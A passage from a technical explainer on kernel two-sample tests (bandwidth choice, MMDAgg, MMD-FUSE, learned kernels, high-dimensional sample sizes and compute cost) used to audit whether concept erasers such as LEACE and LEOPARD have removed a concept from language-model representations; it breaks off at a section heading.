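where ‖ΔΣ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance gap and tr ΔΣ is the difference in total variance. With a gap of 3, this gives 0.0007, and the exact value is 0.0006. A very narrow bandwidth also shrinks MMD², because almost no two examples are close enough to count as similar. At bandwidth 0.1 it is 0.017.

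A small MMD² can still be detectable, because the noise in its estimate shrinks too. The table compares MMD² with the standard deviation of its estimate when the labels are shuffled, for 100 examples per class.

| Bandwidth | MMD² | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0050 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.0085 | 11.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.086 | 0.0075 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.9 |

A test with bandwidth 1 or 1.4 would almost always find the difference, while one with bandwidth 10 would usually miss it because a wide kernel behaves almost like a linear one. Its largest term compares the means with weight 1/σ², and contributes only noise when the means are equal. The variance difference enters with the smaller weight 1/σ⁴. The class means are equal after LEACE, so an audit with too wide a bandwidth can end up repeating the check that LEACE was designed to pass.

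### The median rule

The most common way to choose the bandwidth σ is to set it to the median distance between examples in the pooled sample. Gretton and colleagues proposed this as a compromise between the two extremes at which MMD approaches zero, and called it a heuristic. Saillenfest and Lemberger use the mean distance instead. In the example above, the median distance is about 1.4, which is close to the ideal bandwidth.

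The median-distance rule chooses the kernel using the same data as the test, but the original theory assumed a kernel fixed in advance. Biggs and colleagues showed that the false-positive rate remains correct, because the median distance depends on the pooled examples but not on their labels, so it stays the same when the labels are shuffled. The same argument applies to anything learned without the labels, so an auditor could train an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs) on the pooled representations and test the compressed versions without setting any data aside.

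The median distance is a poor choice of bandwidth when the data vary on one scale and the classes differ on another. In an experiment by Biggs and colleagues, two distributions each had four clusters in a plane, centred at (±20, ±20), and differed only in the spread of one cluster. The median distance was about 40, the gap between neighbouring clusters, but the difference was on a scale of about 1, so tests with the median bandwidth had very low power. Representations that cluster by profession or image class could create the same problem if the erased concept now affects only the arrangement within clusters.

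The rule also gives wide bandwidths in high dimensions because σ² grows in proportion to d, as Yan and Zhang note. For 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the typical squared distance is about 8,192, so σ is about 90. The weight on the squared difference in second moments is then about 1/16,000 of the weight on the squared difference in means. But there are many more second moments than means, so this ratio alone does not determine what a test can detect.

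### Rescaling and whitening

Multiplying all coordinates by the same constant does not change the MMD if the median rule sets the bandwidth σ, because σ scales by the same factor. With a fixed bandwidth, doubling the coordinates is equivalent to halving σ. Published results with a fixed σ are therefore hard to compare unless the representations have the same scale.

Changing the relative scale of the coordinates can change the test's result even with the median rule. Suppose one coordinate has standard deviation 100 in both classes, and a second, independent coordinate follows N(0,1) in one class and N(0,4) in the other. Distances between examples then depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so the median rule sets σ to about 95. MMD² is about 0.00000005, far below the noise of about 0.008 with 100 examples per class. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the pooled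 sample lowers σ to about 1.6 and raises MMD² to 0.030, well above the noise, which is now about 0.006.

Scaling helps here because the difference lies in a direction of low variance. If the difference lay only in the direction of highest variance, scaling would hide it by giving thousands of other coordinates equal weight. An auditor can test both the scaled and unscaled data if the threshold accounts for the two chances to reject.

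Full whitening can also make the MMD test uninformative when there are few examples. If the pooled sample has no more than d + 1 examples in general position, whitening with that sample's own covariance matrix places all the examples at the same distance from each other. Any kernel that depends only on distance then has the same value for every pair, and the MMD estimate is zero however the labels are assigned. This would happen with the test data of Avitan and colleagues for Mistral-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions but only 2,400 test examples. The auditor would have to estimate the whitening matrix from separate examples or standardise each coordinate separately. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) takes the second approach, computing each coordinate's scale from the pooled sample without using labels.

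### Adding and aggregating kernels

The simplest way to avoid relying on one bandwidth is to add several kernels. MMD² is linear in the kernel, so the MMD² of a sum of kernels is the sum of their MMD²s. If any of the kernels is characteristic, so is the sum. Adding the kernels with bandwidths 0.1, 1 and 10 from the table above gives an MMD² of 0.111 and noise of at most 0.014. The ratio of MMD² to noise is therefore at least 7.9, compared with 11.1 for the best of the three kernels and 0.9 for the worst.

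A sum of kernels has fixed weights, however, and uninformative kernels still add noise. If the terms differ greatly in size, one kernel dominates. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) addresses this by combining the kernels' MMD estimates through a Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how noisy each estimate is and for the correlations between estimates.

The MMDAgg test, from *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), keeps the kernels separate and rejects if any of them finds a difference. Like the Romano–Wolf correction, it uses shuffled labels to allow for the overlap between the tests. With r kernels, the procedure is:

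1. Compute MMD² with each kernel on the full sample.
2. Shuffle the labels many times to estimate each kernel's own null distribution.
3. For a trial value u, set each kernel's threshold so that it alone would reject with probability u/r under the null.
4. Use a second batch of shuffles to estimate how often at least one kernel would reject.
5. Find the largest u for which this happens at most 5% of the time, and apply the resulting thresholds to the real statistics.

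MMDAgg keeps the false-positive rate below the chosen level at any sample size. For densities of a given smoothness, it is also guaranteed to detect differences almost as small as any test could, without knowing the smoothness in advance. This power guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension grows. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* ran MMDAgg with 1,999 resamples in each of the two batches and 50 bisection steps to find u.

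### MMD-FUSE

MMD-FUSE (Biggs et al.) merges all the kernels into a single statistic, so it needs only one threshold and one set of shuffles. A plain maximum over the kernels would also be a single statistic, but kernels with larger and noisier estimates would dominate it. And if the set of kernels were very flexible, then for each shuffle of the labels, some kernel would fit the shuffled labels as well as the best kernel fits the real ones.

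The test therefore divides each estimate by a measure of its kernel's size and takes a soft maximum:

FUSE = (1/λ) log [ (1/r) Σₖ exp( λ · MMD²ₖ / √Nₖ ) ].

The sum runs over the r kernels. Nₖ is the sum of the squared kernel values over all pairs in the pooled sample, divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of examples per class. Nₖ doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. The parameter λ sets how closely the result follows the largest term. The result is at most the largest term and at least that term minus log(r)/λ. Biggs and colleagues set λ to √(n(n − 1)), which is almost n.

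They prove that using r kernels raises the MMD² needed for detection by an amount proportional to log(r)/n in the worst case, where only one kernel responds to the difference. Going from 10 kernels to 100 therefore only doubles this increase. The increase is smaller if most kernels respond. Their experiments used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, with bandwidths spaced evenly from half the 5% quantile of the pairwise distances to twice the 95% quantile. Ten bandwidths were enough, and adding more did not reduce power.

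### Kernels learned on a separate split

The third approach is to learn a kernel for the particular difference at hand. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) splits the labelled data in two. On the first part, it trains a neural network g and the bandwidths of two Gaussian kernels, κ and q, which combine into

k(x, y) = [ (1 − ε) κ(g(x), g(y)) + ε ] q(x, y).

The factor q and the small constant ε keep the kernel characteristic even if the network discards useful information. Training maximises the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation under the alternative hypothesis that the classes differ, because this ratio largely determines the test's power in large samples. An ordinary MMD test on the second part of the data then uses the trained kernel without changing it.

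The split prevents false alarms here, as it does when an auditor chooses directions from the data. Shuffling the labels after training could not replace the split, because the kernel would still be fitted to the original labels. But when labelled examples are scarce, the training part may be too small to produce a good kernel. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) addresses this by learning from related testing problems. An auditor with many labelled examples for one concept could use them to prepare a kernel for another concept with few.

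*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) avoids splitting the data by learning the weights of a fixed set of kernels on all of it, then correcting the null distribution for the fact that the same data determined the weights. The correction requires a statistic that is normally distributed under the null, which restricts the method to an estimate of MMD that takes less computation but is less precise. Biggs and colleagues describe the method's power in practice as low.

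A trained probe is closely related to a learned kernel. If f(x) is the probe's output, the kernel f(x)f(y) has f as its only feature, and MMD² is the squared difference between the probe's average outputs in the two classes. The deep-kernel paper treats tests based on a classifier's accuracy as a special case of its method, and reports that maximising test power directly worked better than training with cross-entropy.

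### Reported power

Biggs and colleagues compared these tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs meant to follow the same distribution, so the differences are subtle. Each test had 2,021 images from each set and a 5% false-positive rate. The tests that learn from labelled examples used 1,000 images per set for training and 1,021 for the comparison.

| Test | Images per set in the final comparison | Power |
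|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | 2,021 | 94% |
| MMDAgg | 2,021 | 88% |
| Deep kernel | 1,021 | 74% |
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | 2,021 | 68% |
| Better of two classifier tests | 1,021 | 53% |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth learned on a split | 1,021 | 32% |

Two of the tests used a single Gaussian kernel. The one that split the images to learn its bandwidth had less than half the power of the one that used the median rule, which left all the images for the comparison. The deep kernel also needed a split, but it more than made up for the lost power by learning better features. On another dataset, galaxy images with 12,288 dimensions, it overtook MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg as the number of images grew.

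The ranking may not carry over to erased representations. A network has to learn the structure in raw pixels before it can compare images well, whereas a language model's representations already come from such learning. That might favour the methods that don't split the data. However, a leftover difference confined to a few of several thousand directions would favour a learned kernel, because the distance-based kernels in MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE can't single out those directions.

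### Successors since 2025

Recent work mostly builds on these tests. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (October 2026) uses MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE as benchmarks. It also includes a bandwidth chosen on a split of the data and an "oracle" bandwidth, which indicates how much power a test loses when the best bandwidth is unknown. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) applies the MMD-FUSE statistic to quantum kernels, alone or mixed with classical ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) replaces MMD with kernel estimates of f-divergences, a family that includes relative entropy. These measures depend on the ratio of the two densities instead of their difference, so they can give more weight to regions where both classes are rare but one is much rarer.

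*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) introduces NAMMD, which rescales MMD using the lengths of the two classes' average feature vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared length is the average similarity within a class, which is high when the class is tightly concentrated. Two concentrated classes can therefore have the same MMD as two diffuse ones, but NAMMD separates these cases. A variant, NAMMDFuse, combines several kernels as MMD-FUSE does. The paper mainly uses NAMMD to test whether two distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance. With enough data, an ordinary MMD test will reject equality for any difference, including one too small to help anyone predict the concept.

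## How many samples and how much computing does a kernel test need in thousands of dimensions?

A test with a characteristic kernel will detect any difference between the classes if it has enough examples, but in thousands of dimensions it can need millions. The usual kernels depend on the distance between two representations, and in high dimensions such kernels respond mostly to differences in means, which LEACE has already removed.

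### Why the kernel becomes almost linear

If two independent representations each have 4,096 uncorrelated normal coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between them averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181, or about 2% of the mean. Almost all pairs are therefore about equally far apart, and a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth gives nearly every pair a value between 0.59 and 0.62.

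Over such a narrow range, the kernel is close to a straight line. Yan and Zhang therefore replace it with a Taylor series. They write the kernel as f(s), where s is the squared distance divided by d, and expand it around the typical value τ:

f(s) = f(τ) + f′(τ)(s − τ) + ½ f″(τ)(s − τ)² + …

Because s − τ is of order 1/√d, each term is about √d times smaller than the one before. The terms also contribute different moments to MMD²:

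- The linear term contributes the squared distance between the class means, times 2|f′(τ)|/d.
- If the means are equal, the quadratic term contributes about f″(τ) [2‖ΔΣ‖² + (tr ΔΣ)²] / d², which is zero only if the covariances are equal.
- If the covariances are equal too, everything that remains is at most of order 1/d².

Once the means are equal, the linear term contributes only sampling noise, with standard deviation

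(2√2/d) |f′(τ)| √tr(Σ²) (1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

For uncorrelated coordinates, this noise is proportional to 1/(N√d), where N is the total number of examples in both classes. After LEACE, the covariance signal used by the test shrinks as 1/d², much faster than the noise, which shrinks as 1/√d.

### Sample sizes for each order of moment

Setting signal equal to noise gives the sample size at which a covariance gap becomes detectable when the total variances agree:

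N ≈ d^(3/2) / ‖ΔΣ‖².

Yan and Zhang derive the exact power for this case only when N grows more slowly than d, so using the formula for larger samples is an extrapolation. For higher moments, they prove that if the first 2(r − 1) moments agree and N grows more slowly than d^(2r − 5/2), the test rejects no more often than it would if the classes were identical.

| What the classes share | Largest possible order of MMD² | Scale of N needed | Value at d = 4,096 |
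|---|---|---|---|
| Means and total variance | 1/d | d^(1/2) | 64 |
| First two moments | 1/d² | d^(3/2) | 262,000 |
| First four moments | 1/d⁴ | d^(7/2) | 4 trillion |

Yan and Zhang checked the second row with 50-dimensional data. One class had normal coordinates and the other Poisson coordinates, with the same mean and variance. As predicted, power stayed close to the false-positive rate while N was small compared with d^(3/2), which is about 350 here.

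These asymptotic scales describe how the required sample grows with d, but they omit constant factors, which can be large. The next table includes those factors and gives the number of examples per class needed to detect each of four differences at d = 4,096 with 80% power at the 5% level. Class 0 has independent standard normal coordinates, and the kernel is Gaussian with the median bandwidth. For comparison, the table also includes Li and Chen's test, which estimates ‖ΔΣ‖² from squared inner products.

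| How class 1 differs | Best classifier's accuracy | Li and Chen's test | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variance is 1.1 | 98% | 1,000 | 90 |
| One direction has variance 4 | 66% | 4,500 | 550,000 |
| Every pair has covariance +0.001 or −0.001, with random signs | 93% | 2,400 | 440,000 |
| Every coordinate is +1 or −1 | 100% | No useful power | 240 million |

The kernel test does well in the first row because small differences in variance add up to a large difference in total variance. In the second and third rows, it needs more than a hundred times as many examples as Li and Chen's test, whose statistic has no linear term to add noise. Squared inner products are therefore a better choice than a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth for an auditor who mainly suspects a covariance gap after LEACE.

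The required sample in the last row is about 900 times the 262,000 in the previous table. But a handful of examples would be enough to find the difference by comparing lengths, because every representation in class 1 has length exactly 64, while lengths in class 0 vary.

A narrower bandwidth helps somewhat. For the Gaussian kernel, Yan and Zhang show that the signal-to-noise ratio for a covariance gap is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ² halves the number of examples needed. In simulations at d = 800, narrower bandwidths also gave more power. The 1/σ² scaling assumes σ² stays proportional to d, so it doesn't apply to kernels that are much narrower.

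### Keeping the difference fixed as the dimension grows

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) identifies two mistakes that led many researchers, before this theory existed, to believe that kernel tests work well in high dimensions.

Estimating MMD² accurately is different from testing whether it is zero. The error in the estimate does not grow with the dimension, but the true MMD² can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, which makes a difference harder to detect.

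The second issue was that some experiments shifted the mean of every coordinate by the same amount, so each added dimension brought more evidence and made the problem easier. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the relative entropy between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows.

In one of their examples, a single coordinate has variance 4 in one class and 1 in the other, and all other coordinates are standard normal in both. The relative entropy between the classes stays at 0.81 as the dimension d grows, but MMD² with the median bandwidth falls as 1/d². The test's power declined with dimension for every bandwidth they tried, from a constant up to one proportional to d.

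They also found that no bandwidth rule was best in every case. The median rule gave the highest power for normal distributions with different means, but much wider bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions tested with a Laplace kernel.

### Do these rates apply to real representations?

Yan and Zhang assume that each representation is a linear mixture of independent variables. They also assume that the largest variance in any direction stays bounded as d grows, while the total variance grows in proportion to d. This second assumption excludes data in which a few directions account for much of the variance, as they often do in language models.

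Distances concentrate less in such data. For normal data, the relative spread of the squared distances is √(2/k), where

k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

For uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, k equals d. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, k is only 48 at d = 4,096, and the spread is 20% rather than 2%. An auditor can measure this spread on the edited representations to see how far they are from the case Yan and Zhang analyse.

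As with covariance estimates, this helps detect differences only in high-variance directions, and whitening would undo the benefit. In this example, doubling the variance of the 100th direction produces a signal about 10,000 times weaker than doubling the variance of the first.

Representations may also lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. Researchers estimate this number, called the intrinsic dimension, by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 across six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that the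 intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and Avitan and colleagues applied their erasers in the middle layers too.

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that for data on such a surface, the test's power depends on the intrinsic dimension D and not on d. Let Δ₂ be the squared difference between the two class densities, integrated over the surface. With a small bandwidth γ, only nearby points count as similar, and MMD² is approximately proportional to γᴰΔ₂. The proof bounds the noise by a multiple of √(γᴰ/n), where n is the number of examples. The bandwidth must also be small enough not to blur the difference, which requires γ^β to be small compared with √Δ₂. Here β, which is at most 2, measures how smooth the densities are. Together, these conditions give

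n ≳ Δ₂^−(2 + D/2β).

With D = 20 and β = 2, the exponent is 7, so halving Δ₂ multiplies the required sample by 128. If D were 4,096, the exponent would be 1,026. Detecting small differences therefore takes far fewer samples when the intrinsic dimension is low, though it still takes many.

The guarantee requires the bandwidth to shrink as the sample grows, but the median distance stays roughly constant. In Cheng and Xie's experiments on handwritten digits, bandwidths much smaller than the median gave better results. The rate may not be the best possible, because the same analysis gives the same rate for a linear-time version of the test, which uses far fewer pairs.

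The theory also allows noise around the surface if its standard deviation in each coordinate is below about γ/√d, which is γ/64 at d = 4,096. But it treats this noise as irrelevant to the comparison, so it doesn't guarantee that a kernel test will detect an erased concept that remains only in small variations away from the surface.

### Limits that apply to other methods

Some of these sample sizes reflect a poor choice of statistic, and others the difficulty of the problem. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) study two problems that help separate these causes. In both, class 0 is standard normal in d dimensions and class 1 differs only along one unknown direction. In the first, class 1 has a larger variance along that direction. In the second, the two classes have equal means and covariances and first differ in the fourth moment.

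The first problem needs about d examples. For the second, Székely and colleagues prove that no method can reliably distinguish the classes when the number of examples grows more slowly than d. Slightly faster growth may be enough for a method with unlimited computing power. They illustrate this in low dimensions with a search over every direction whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The number of such directions doubles with each added dimension, so the search quickly becomes infeasible.

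Researchers have studied practical methods by analysing polynomials of limited degree in the whole dataset, and found that these need about d² examples. A statistic based on fourth powers of inner products achieves this rate. For a difference of fixed size along one direction, its signal doesn't depend on d, and its noise is proportional to d²/n.

| Method | Only the variance differs | Only the fourth and higher moments differ |
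|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | d, or 4,096 | d, or 4,096 |
| Low-degree polynomials | d, or 4,096 | d², or 17 million |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth proportional to √d | d^(3/2), or 262,000 | d^(7/2), or 4 trillion |

The last row applies Yan and Zhang's expansion to a difference along one direction. The Gaussian kernel does far worse than polynomials can, but even polynomials need millions of examples for the second problem. No method could rule out such a difference with a few thousand labelled examples if the data are otherwise standard normal. If the auditor already knew the direction, a few hundred might be enough, because the difficulty lies in finding it.

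Székely and colleagues also trained two-layer neural networks on both problems and compared them with random-feature classifiers, which train only the output layer. The networks learned the variance difference from about d examples per class, while the random-feature models needed about d². For the fourth-moment difference, the networks needed about d² examples, and the random-feature models performed at chance even with that many. A kernel chosen in advance has a similar disadvantage.

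### What remains of the low-degree conjecture

The d² bound is proven only for low-degree polynomials. Extending it to every efficient algorithm depends on the low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018. A polynomial's advantage is the difference between its averages under the two hypotheses, divided by its standard deviation under the null. According to the conjecture, for problems with enough symmetry and some random noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish the hypotheses if the advantage stays bounded for all polynomials up to a degree slightly above the logarithm of the problem size.

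Early counterexamples relied on exact algebraic structure that a little noise would destroy. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of the method, argues that the predicted threshold still marks a "robust" computational limit in such cases, and that this limit may matter more than the true one.

Later counterexamples also work with noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a stronger version of the low-degree conjecture, which linked higher degrees to longer running times. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version.

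Mao constructs random graphs in which any small set of edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have zero advantage in distinguishing them from fully random graphs. Another algorithm can distinguish them in time proportional to the size of the graph, even after a small fixed fraction of the edges has changed at random. It multiplies entries of the adjacency matrix and checks whether the rank of the resulting matrix is too low. A variant of the construction works with normally distributed data.

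The general conjecture therefore no longer supports the claim that every efficient method needs d² examples to detect a fourth-moment difference. The bound for low-degree polynomials still holds, and Székely and colleagues note that earlier work on statistical-query algorithms, another restricted class, gives the same d² rate. Mao's graphs have an algebraic structure taken from error-correcting codes, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure. No one has shown that erased representations contain it, but as with encrypted concepts, no general theorem rules it out.

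### Computing cost

The full MMD test compares every pair of examples, so it takes about N²d operations per kernel. With 7,200 examples at d = 4,096, that is 26 million pairs and about 100 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in under a second. Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths can reuse the same distances.

At this size, labelled examples are a tighter constraint than computing. Computing requirements become a problem if the auditor tries to make up for low statistical power with more data. At 550,000 examples per class, storing the kernel values would take almost five terabytes. Computing requirements also matter when someone computes the statistic thousands of times, for example while training an eraser.

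The simplest way to save time is to use fewer pairs. A block test divides the data into blocks with B examples per class, computes MMD² in each, and averages the results. This reduces the computation to about NBd operations but increases the noise by a factor of about √(n/B), where n is the number of examples per class. With n = 3,600 and B = 60, the estimate is about eight times noisier. The linear-time test uses the smallest block size, B = 2, which makes the estimate 60 times noisier. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) included this test in timing comparisons but left it out of the power comparisons because its power is often low.

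Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2023) prove in *Compress Then Test* that subsampling methods of this kind need quadratic time to match the full test's power. The linear-time test would need about 13 million examples per class to match the noise of a full test with 3,600.

Avoiding shuffling also saves time. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025) modifies the statistic so that it approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the classes have the same distribution. The threshold then comes from a formula, and the reported loss of power is minor.

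### Random features and compression

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an explicit list of features. The Gaussian kernel is the average of cos(ωᵀ(x − y)) over random vectors ω whose coordinates are normal with variance 1/σ². The auditor draws R such vectors, computes the cosine and sine of ωᵀx for each example, and compares the class averages of these 2R numbers. This takes about NRd operations, which saves time when R is well below N.

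*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) proves that if the number of random features, R, is fixed, the test's power stays close to its false-positive rate for infinitely many pairs of different distributions, however large the sample. This is because the test checks only R random directions and frequencies, and two different distributions can match on all of them.

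If R grows with the sample, even very slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference. R must grow faster to match the full test's guarantee for small differences, but Choi and Kim show that the test can still do this in less than quadratic time when the densities are smooth enough. For some distributions, including normal ones, linear time is enough to detect differences in MMD at the best possible rate.

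Compress Then Test keeps the original kernel but reduces the number of examples:

1. Divide each class into equal bins.
2. Replace each bin with a much smaller set of its own points, chosen to keep the average kernel features almost unchanged.
3. Compute MMD² from the selected points.
4. Shuffle whole bins between the classes to find the threshold.

The compression happens only once, and as few as 39 shuffles can be enough. In experiments, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found the method and its extensions 20 to 200 times faster than other approximate tests, with no loss of power. A version that compressed the data before computing random features did best.

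For a Gaussian kernel and data with exponentially decaying tails, one bound on the compression error contains the logarithm of the sample size raised to the power (3d + 5)/2, where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 4,096, that power is about 6,100, so the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. The method may still work well, but the auditor would have to check this directly.

| Method | Approximate operations | Effect on power |
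|---|---|---|
| Full test | N²d | None |
| Blocks of B examples per class | NBd | Noise rises by about √(n/B) |
| Linear-time test | Nd | Noise rises by about √n |
| R random Fourier features | NRd | Can miss some differences at any sample size if R is fixed |
| Compress Then Test | Nearly linear in N | No loss in experiments, but no useful guarantee at large d |

### Measuring power with a planted difference

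None of these formulas gives the power of a particular audit, because real representations violate their assumptions. The auditor can measure it by adding a known difference to the real data and counting how often the test detects it. Reddi and colleagues describe the usual procedure for simulated data. It can be adapted to edited representations as follows:

1. Pool the two classes and assign the examples at random to two groups of the original sizes. Any real difference between the classes is now spread across both groups.
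2. Change the examples in one group to create a difference of known size.
3. Run the whole audit, including the choice of bandwidth and the shuffles, and record whether it rejects.
4. Repeat with new random groups. The share of rejections estimates the power.

With 200 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated power is about 3 percentage points when power is 80%. Running the procedure with nothing planted also checks the false-positive rate.

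The two problems of Székely and colleagues suggest what to plant. Let u be an eigenvector of the pooled covariance matrix with length 1, s the standard deviation along it, and t = uᵀ(x − μ) the example's position along it. To plant a covariance difference, draw g from a standard normal distribution for each example and replace x with

x + √β s g u.

This multiplies the variance along u by 1 + β and leaves the expected mean unchanged. To plant a higher-order difference, let g be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and shrink the result so that the variance returns to its original value:

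x + [ (t + √β s g) / √(1 + β) − t ] u.

If t is roughly normal, its kurtosis falls from 3 to 3 − 2β²/(1 + β)², or about 1.35 when β = 10. Choosing an eigenvector makes t uncorrelated with the perpendicular directions. Along any other direction, the shrinking step would also change covariances, and the test might detect those changes instead.

The auditor should repeat the check along high- and low-variance eigenvectors, since the power can differ greatly between them. A weak difference spread over many directions needs its own check. Trials along one direction take little compute because only one component of each distance changes, so the auditor can update the stored distances instead of recomputing them from scratch.

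Increasing β until the audit rejects 80% of the time gives the smallest difference of that type that the audit can reliably detect. That difference can also be expressed as classifier accuracy. For normal data, β = 3 makes one variance four times the other, so a classifier that knew the direction could reach 66% accuracy.

A planted check can show that an audit has almost no chance of finding such a difference. With 1,200 examples per class and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, the formulas above give the median-bandwidth kernel a power of 5.1% for β = 3, barely above the false-positive rate. Li and Chen's test reaches about 16%. The largest eigenvalue of the changed group's sample covariance would be about 8.6, just above the noise limit of 8.1, so a test based on it would usually detect the difference.

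## What happens when an eraser is trained to minimise the statistic used in the audit?

Several recent erasers learn their map by minimising MMD or HSIC, which an auditor might also use to check the result. A low value is then weak evidence of erasure, because the eraser was trained directly to lower it. In published experiments, probes still recovered the concept from the output of such erasers.

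### LEOPARD, a projection trained on MMD

Saillenfest and Lemberger call their method LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection, which keeps r dimensions of the representation and deletes the rest. The projection has the form P = UUᵀ, where U is a d × r matrix, and gradient descent minimises

γ ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²,

where MMD² compares the two classes after the projection. The first term keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 times the root-mean-square distance between examples. When training ends, LEOPARD replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

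The user chooses the rank r. A lower rank removes more of the concept, but also more of everything else. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on three kinds of representation:

- GloVe word vectors, where the concept was whether a word is male-biased, female-biased or neutral
- BERT representations of biographies, where it was gender
- representations of tweets from DeepMoji, a sentiment model, where it was the writer's dialect (African-American or Standard American English).

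Their main runs used batches of 10,777, 8,192 and 2,048 examples respectively, and they also tried batches as small as 512.

In a second, "cascaded" version, a form of LEACE first removes the differences between the class means, and LEOPARD then learns a projection of what remains. A linear map keeps equal means equal, so the class means still match on the fitting data afterwards. The table gives the accuracy of nonlinear probes, with the same rank for both versions of LEOPARD. LEACE alone deletes only one or two dimensions.

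| Representation | Rank | Chance | LEACE alone | LEOPARD | LEACE, then LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, male- or female-biased | 125 of 300 | 50.0% | 96.3% | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| BERT, gender | 150 of 768 | 53.5% | 98.6% | 82.1% | 55.9% |
| DeepMoji, dialect | 50 of 300 | 50.0% | 84.5% | 70.2% | 67.6% |

On GloVe, the standard version needed a reduction to rank 75 to reach 57.3%, while the cascaded version reached 51.8% with 50 more dimensions. The cascaded version's advantage on biographies also holds when both versions preserve about the same amount of useful information. When profession accuracy was 68%, down from 80% before erasure, the gender probe reached 69.0% after the standard version and 57.3% after the cascaded one.

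Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that strong linear signals are hard to remove by training on MMD alone. Their evidence is indirect, since they report only nonlinear probes, but it is hard to explain otherwise why deleting one or two directions first helps so much. The benefit depends on the data. In GloVe, the gender labels come from each word's position along a single direction, so the linear signal is unusually strong. For dialect, the cascaded version gained at most 3.3 points at equal rank and did slightly worse at the lowest rank.

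### How a near-zero loss can leave a mean difference

With these kernels, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. But training makes the MMD small rather than zero, and distributions with a small MMD can still have a useful difference in means.

Suppose 125 uncorrelated coordinates remain after projection, each with variance 1, and two equally common classes differ only in their means. The table gives MMD² with LEOPARD's five bandwidths and the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

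| Distance between means | MMD² | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.131 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.0055 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.0014 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.0005 | 56% |

A classifier still reaches 69% accuracy after the loss has fallen by 96%, and 60% after it has fallen by 99%. This is because, when the means are close, MMD² is proportional to the square of the distance between them, while the classifier's advantage over chance is proportional to the distance itself. The loss therefore flattens out before the linear signal is gone. LEACE avoids this problem because it computes the mean difference and removes it in one step.

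Another limit is sampling noise, which gives the MMD² estimate in this example a standard deviation of about 0.0007 in a batch of 512. That is larger than the 0.0005 in the last row, so one batch gives little evidence of whether that difference remains, although the noise partly averages out over many training steps.

Noise does not seem to be the main cause in LEOPARD's case. Smaller batches often helped the standard version. On GloVe at rank 200, probe accuracy fell from 77.5% with the full batch to 74.8% with batches of 512. The same change hurt the cascaded version, raising accuracy from 65.2% to 72.8%. Smaller batches allow more training steps in the same number of passes through the data, which may help the standard version because it still has a large mean difference to remove. The cascaded version has only subtler differences left, so it may suffer more from the noise.

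The final rounding step may also restore part of the signal. During training, UUᵀ need not be an exact projection, so the optimiser can lower the MMD by shrinking the direction of the mean difference instead of deleting it. On GloVe at rank 125, shrinking one direction to a tenth of its length adds about 0.01 to the loss, less than the 0.131 in the first row of the table. If that direction is still among the r that LEOPARD keeps, rounding restores both its full length and the mean difference. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that the unrounded matrix may erase better. They don't report the final MMD before or after rounding, so the size of this effect is unknown.

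### FaRM and KRaM under two sets of probes

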